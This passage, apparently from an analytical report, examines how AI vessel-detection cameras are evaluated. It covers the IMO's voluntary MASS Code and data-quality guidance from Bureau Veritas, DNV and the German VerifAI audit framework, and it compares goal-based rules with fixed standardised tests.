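The recall is much higher than the 80% of movable obstacles that the best network found in the LaRS images, but the figures may not be comparable. LaRS tests a network on single images, whereas a camera on a voyage records each vessel many times. A detector with an independent 20% chance of finding a boat in each image would find it at least once in 20 images nearly 99% of the time. If Lloyd's Register counted each vessel once, its recall is weak evidence of how far away the system first detected each one.

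MarineLink does not report the weather or how the testers established which targets were real. If they compiled their list of real targets from radar, AIS and the cameras under test, it would omit any wooden boat that all three missed. If there were sixty such boats, the true recall would be 729/799, or 91%.

Separate logs from two lookouts can be used to estimate how many boats nobody recorded. Suppose one lookout logs 60 small boats, the other logs 50, and 45 appear in both logs. The estimated total is 60 × 50/45 ≈ 67. The logs contain 65 different boats, so about two went unrecorded. This works only if the lookouts miss boats independently. Fog hides the same boats from both, so the estimate would be too low when visibility is poor.

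Orca AI's 2026 study covered far more sailing, following 139 vessels over more than 10.8 million nautical miles. High-severity close encounters fell by 52% between the "early adaptation period" and months 10 to 12. MarineLink credits the figures to Orca AI and NorthStandard, a marine insurer.

Better detection is only one possible reason for the fall in encounters. The ships already had the system during the early period, so the study compares earlier and later use of it rather than ships with and without it. Routes, seasons and crews may also have changed. If the system itself counts the encounters, a software update that removes false targets would lower the count without making any ship safer.

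Coaching may have helped too. The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill* describes how managers at the shipping company Seaspan used Orca AI data to analyse how captains manoeuvred into and out of port. The managers gave the captains feedback and saw immediate safety improvements. This benefit comes from reviewing recorded manoeuvres, and it could occur even if the cameras never found a boat that the crew had missed.

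A comparison group would separate some of these causes. Suppose severe encounters fall from 100 to 48 per million miles on ships with the system's alerts, and from 100 to 70 on similar ships without them. The alerts would then account for a 31% reduction, from 70 to 48, rather than the full 52%. Orca AI could run such a trial by installing its cameras on every ship and switching on the alerts ship by ship in random order.

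Even that trial would measure the system as an aid to a human watchkeeper, so it would not show how safe the ship would be if the system kept watch alone. The results would also need to be reported separately for fog, darkness and rough seas.

### The MASS Code

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), adopted by resolution MSC.595(111), took effect on 1 July 2026 and is not mandatory. It applies to cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions, but only when the flag government considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. More automation does not by itself make a ship a MASS. A learned camera system that only advises the crew of a conventional ship may therefore never go through the code's approval process.

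Under section 8.3.2.2, an autonomous system should operate within its operational design domain (ODD) and be able to detect whether it is doing so. Suppose a ship's camera detector needs visibility of at least 2 nautical miles, and fog reduces visibility to 1. The detector is outside its ODD, but the ship can slow down and rely on radar. As long as the whole ship stays within its operational envelope, the code classes this as a degraded state. If the radar then fails and the ship leaves its envelope, it should enter a predefined fallback state. If that is not possible, a contingency plan applies.

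Operators should get an alert when a critical system leaves its ODD or is about to. This is probably the code's most useful provision on data quality, because it means the ship's systems have to detect fog rather than rely on the detector's confidence. But an ODD that consists of limits on wind, waves and visibility does not account for gaps in the training images. If those images included no kayaks, a system could miss one on a clear day while correctly reporting that it is within its ODD.

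The code directly addresses data quality in one sentence, in section 9.9, which calls for data management systems that ensure "data accuracy, integrity, and quality". It does not include the longer list of dimensions that IACS submitted to IMO in 2024. Section 10.8, on unintended bias, is also a single sentence. For robustness, the code calls for systems to work effectively in adverse conditions and for developers to test their software throughout its life. The chapters on system design and software call for auditable data sources but do not mention training data.

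Under an annex on the approval process, the developer's test plan should cover "incorrect and unexpected inputs and input sequences and timing", which would include a frozen camera image, a late AIS report or a sudden jump in the GNSS position. Simulation can form part of the testing but should not replace tests on the full-scale ship. While these tests continue, a ship may sail under a provisional certificate in an area and for a period that the flag government specifies.

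### Records for accident investigators

Ships should keep logs for at least 30 days, detailed enough to reconstruct all operations, including automated decisions. These logs will matter when a learned system is involved in an accident. Bad sensor data contributed to the near grounding of the Rosco Poplar, but the ship did not use a learned model to navigate.

To blame an accident on training data, investigators would need to run the same version of the model on the recorded images and show that it misses the other vessel. They would then have to show that the training set lacked similar vessels. The strongest evidence would be a second version of the model that was trained with such vessels added and detects the one in the accident.

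The logging section does not specify whether the ship should keep its camera images, or whether anyone should keep the model and its training set. Images are expensive to store. A 5-megapixel colour camera recording 15 frames a second without compression produces about 590 terabytes in 30 days. Compression reduces this greatly but may erase a faint, distant boat. Keeping every released version of the model takes far less space and would preserve evidence that a routine software update could otherwise remove, much as replacing the Rosco Poplar's GPS units removed evidence.

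### Navigation and the missing numbers

Chapter 16 sets goals for navigation. An autonomous navigation system should continuously monitor its surroundings, predict how the situation will develop and follow the COLREGs. It should take avoiding action in good time and without creating another intolerable risk. The master has to approve the voyage plan. People in control need a simple, independent way to override the system immediately, and the ship needs another safe way to operate if the system fails.

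The chapter also calls for all data necessary for safe navigation to be available and for the system's input to be machine-readable. The Rosco Poplar's false position would have met both conditions. Whether such an error would make a system fail the assessment depends on the tests that the developer and the government agree on.

There is no minimum detection distance, recall or passing distance. Human operators should have "ample time" to take control, but this is not defined in seconds. An annex suggests limiting traffic density to "X" ships within six nautical miles. The organisation seeking approval must propose X and limits on visibility and sea state, and agree the evaluation criteria with the flag government.

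The general criterion is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, which is hard to measure directly. Suppose conventional ships have one serious collision per 100 ship-years. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous ships do no worse, their operators would need about 300 ship-years without a collision, or 30 ships for ten years. Developers would probably retrain the models many times in that period. Approval therefore has to depend on indirect measures such as recall and passing distance, and the code gives no figures for how well human watchkeepers do on these.

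IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives a timetable for replacing the voluntary code with a mandatory one. In December 2026, the Maritime Safety Committee is due to re-establish a working group to design an "experience-building phase" for the voluntary code. Work on the mandatory code is due in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032.

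The committee also approved a change that is expected to let ships use the VHF data exchange system (VDES) as an alternative to AIS from 2028. VDES adds authentication, which makes it harder to broadcast under another ship's identity. If a crew unknowingly broadcasts a false GNSS position, however, authentication would not correct it, and the message would still carry a valid signature.

### What developers have to show about their data

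Several organisations have written more detailed guidance. The French classification society Bureau Veritas publishes *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (NI692, 2025). DNV has separate recommended practices for AI and for data: *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023) and *Assurance of data quality management* (2023). In Germany, a Fraunhofer research centre and the federal maritime agency developed a framework for auditing AI products, which Koch, Stach and colleagues describe in *VerifAI*.

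| Guidance | Main evidence on data | Who sets the pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| IMO's MASS Code | Data management that ensures quality; tests with incorrect and unexpected inputs | The applicant and the flag government |
| Bureau Veritas | Origin, selection, processing and likely biases of every data set; quality conditions; test reports | The developer and operator, subject to Bureau Veritas's agreement |
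| DNV, on data | Measurements against criteria for the particular use; an assessment of how well the organisation manages data | Depends on the use |
| Koch and colleagues | Value ranges and distributions of the training data; any public data sets used | The manufacturer, subject to the auditor's checks |

### Bureau Veritas and DNV

The Bureau Veritas guidelines are the most comprehensive. For each data set, the developer and operator should record its source, why they chose it, how it was preprocessed and what biases it may have. The sample form describes a data set in which most images were taken in daylight and small vessels are under-represented. Both gaps also appear in the public image collections, and a buyer who saw them on a form could ask for tests at night and with small boats.

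The developer and operator should also set conditions for at least ten dimensions of data quality. One of these is how well the data represent the real world, which general checks on live data mostly miss. Automatic safeguards aboard the ship should respond when inputs fail their quality limits, stop arriving or come from outside the intended domain. The operator should log these checks and watch for drift.

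Some of the recommendations are easy to satisfy without solving the problem they address. One is that the training set should not share "instances" with other data sets. Two neighbouring video frames are arguably different instances, so a developer could split one video between training and testing and still technically comply. A rule against sharing recordings or voyages would be safer.

The sample test report also judges accuracy on out-of-distribution inputs only by the average. The example passes with an average of 0.82 against a minimum of 0.80, although its lowest score is 0.76. These figures are only illustrative, but developers may well copy them. Bureau Veritas can reject a developer's criteria, and it would be sensible to apply the minimum to the worst condition as well as the average.

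The sample operating log also records an error rate during heavy rain, with no explanation of how the ship measured it without labelled images. The guidelines exclude the integration of a learned model into a larger system, though many of the failures described earlier occur there, such as when fusion software relies on a camera in fog or matches a ship's name to the wrong radar echo.

DNV's data practice provides a framework for measuring data against criteria that suit the context, but it leaves more of the detail to the user, who must work out how to check the data in each context. It also includes an assessment of the organisation responsible for the data, which is useful because one clean data set does not show that the supplier will notice when a sensor starts to drift.

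DNV's *Building trust in data for AI* divides data quality into syntactic, semantic and pragmatic quality, or roughly correct form, correct meaning and fitness for use. A fishing boat's speed stuck at zero has the correct form but the wrong meaning. A true position that arrives once every ten minutes has the correct form and meaning but is of little use for avoiding a collision. For DNV, verification checks form and meaning against specified requirements, while validation tests whether the data suit their intended use. A developer therefore needs evidence from that use as well as a report that the files are complete and correctly formatted.

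DNV's practice for AI describes how to build knowledge of a system's properties and behaviour to increase confidence that it will meet expectations. Hafver (2025), in a presentation for DNV, recommends updating the evidence frequently because AI systems change, and taking a modular approach because responsibility for them is spread among several organisations. A ship's detector might involve a camera maker, a company that labels images, a software developer and a shipowner, so each needs to know which part of the evidence it must supply.

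### The German VerifAI framework

VerifAI is closer to a conventional equipment test. The manufacturer divides its product into modules, such as one that finds ships in images and another that calculates their bearings. For each module, it states the ODD, the expected outputs and the criteria for success. It also describes the range and distribution of values in its training data and names any public data sets it used.

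The auditor then obtains different data that fit this description and runs the module on them without examining how it works inside. The auditor also tests the module outside its ODD, where it should be inactive. In the study's example, a camera works only in daylight and good visibility, so its ship-finding module should produce no output when given images of fog or darkness. This would be a practical way to check whether a system meets the MASS Code's provision that it should detect when it has left its ODD.

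Obtaining the data may be the hardest part. The team surveyed 18 products, all of which used colour cameras. In a shorter article on the study (*VerifAI*), Stach, Koch and colleagues point out that radar and AIS have established standards for exchanging data but maritime cameras do not, which makes each audit more laborious. They suggest recording new images, altering existing ones or generating artificial ones. The developer cannot have trained on newly generated images, but a generator may draw fog badly or leave out the small boats that matter most, so a detector's score on such images needs checking against real recordings.

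The manufacturer can also look at sample test data and object if the data do not match its expectations. This helps catch misunderstandings, such as a wrong camera angle. However, the manufacturer could also object to images that are realistic but difficult, so the auditor should keep the final test set private.

In the example, the ship-finding module has to identify 95% of ships and mistake no more than 5% of non-ships for ships. The camera takes 15 images a second, or 54,000 an hour. If the 5% limit applied to each image of an empty sea, it would allow 2,700 false detections an hour. A pass mark therefore has to be defined per image, per object or per hour of operation.

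Koch and colleagues consider only frozen models, which do not change after approval, because a model that keeps learning could perform differently from the one the auditor tested. A new camera requires another audit, as does retraining the model to recognise more kinds of object. After such retraining, the auditor also repeats the old tests to check whether the model has lost any earlier abilities. Audits can also be due at fixed intervals, to catch changes in the waters or traffic.

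### Goals or fixed tests

Goal-based rules suit a technology that changes quickly. IMO wrote the code to be technology-neutral and to avoid unintended barriers to new designs. A single pass mark can also be wrong for particular waters. If two ships head towards each other at 10 knots, the gap between them closes at 20 knots, so a system required to give 12 minutes' warning must detect the other ship at 4 nautical miles. That range is reasonable in the open ocean, but no camera could achieve it on a river where the next bend is half a mile away. Developers can also tune a system to a test they know in advance, as they can with benchmark encounters for collision avoidance.

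DNV has a more fundamental objection to one-off tests. Its certificates are normally valid for three to five years, but it argues that each new data point could invalidate a certificate for an AI system. That worry is reasonable for a model that keeps learning but overstated for a frozen model, which normally gives the same answer to the same input however long it has been in service. A frozen model's test results remain accurate, but the ship may have moved to waters that the test did not cover. The continuous monitoring and regular updates to the evidence that DNV prefers therefore make sense for both kinds of model, as an addition to the test.

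The strongest argument for fixed tests is that they make results comparable. Under the MASS Code, two governments could approve the same detector under different recall requirements, or reject a better one. The developer also helps set the criteria the government will use to judge its product, and a small maritime administration may not have the staff to challenge them. A ship that changes flag needs a new certificate, so the next government may have to settle the same questions again. A fixed test is also easy to repeat after every retraining, which would quickly show whether an update had made the model worse in fog.

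It would probably be better to standardise how developers measure performance, but let the required score depend on the ship and its waters. Every developer could report recall at the same distances, with separate results for fog, darkness, rough seas and small craft, and state how many independent recordings each result comes from. Someone other than the developer should supply the test data, as in VerifAI. Governments could then require a higher score for an uncrewed ship in a busy strait than for a camera that assists a full crew in mid-ocean.

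The experience-building phase is a good time to collect these figures. If governments report only which ships they approved, the people drafting the mandatory code in 2028 will have little basis for choosing its numbers.
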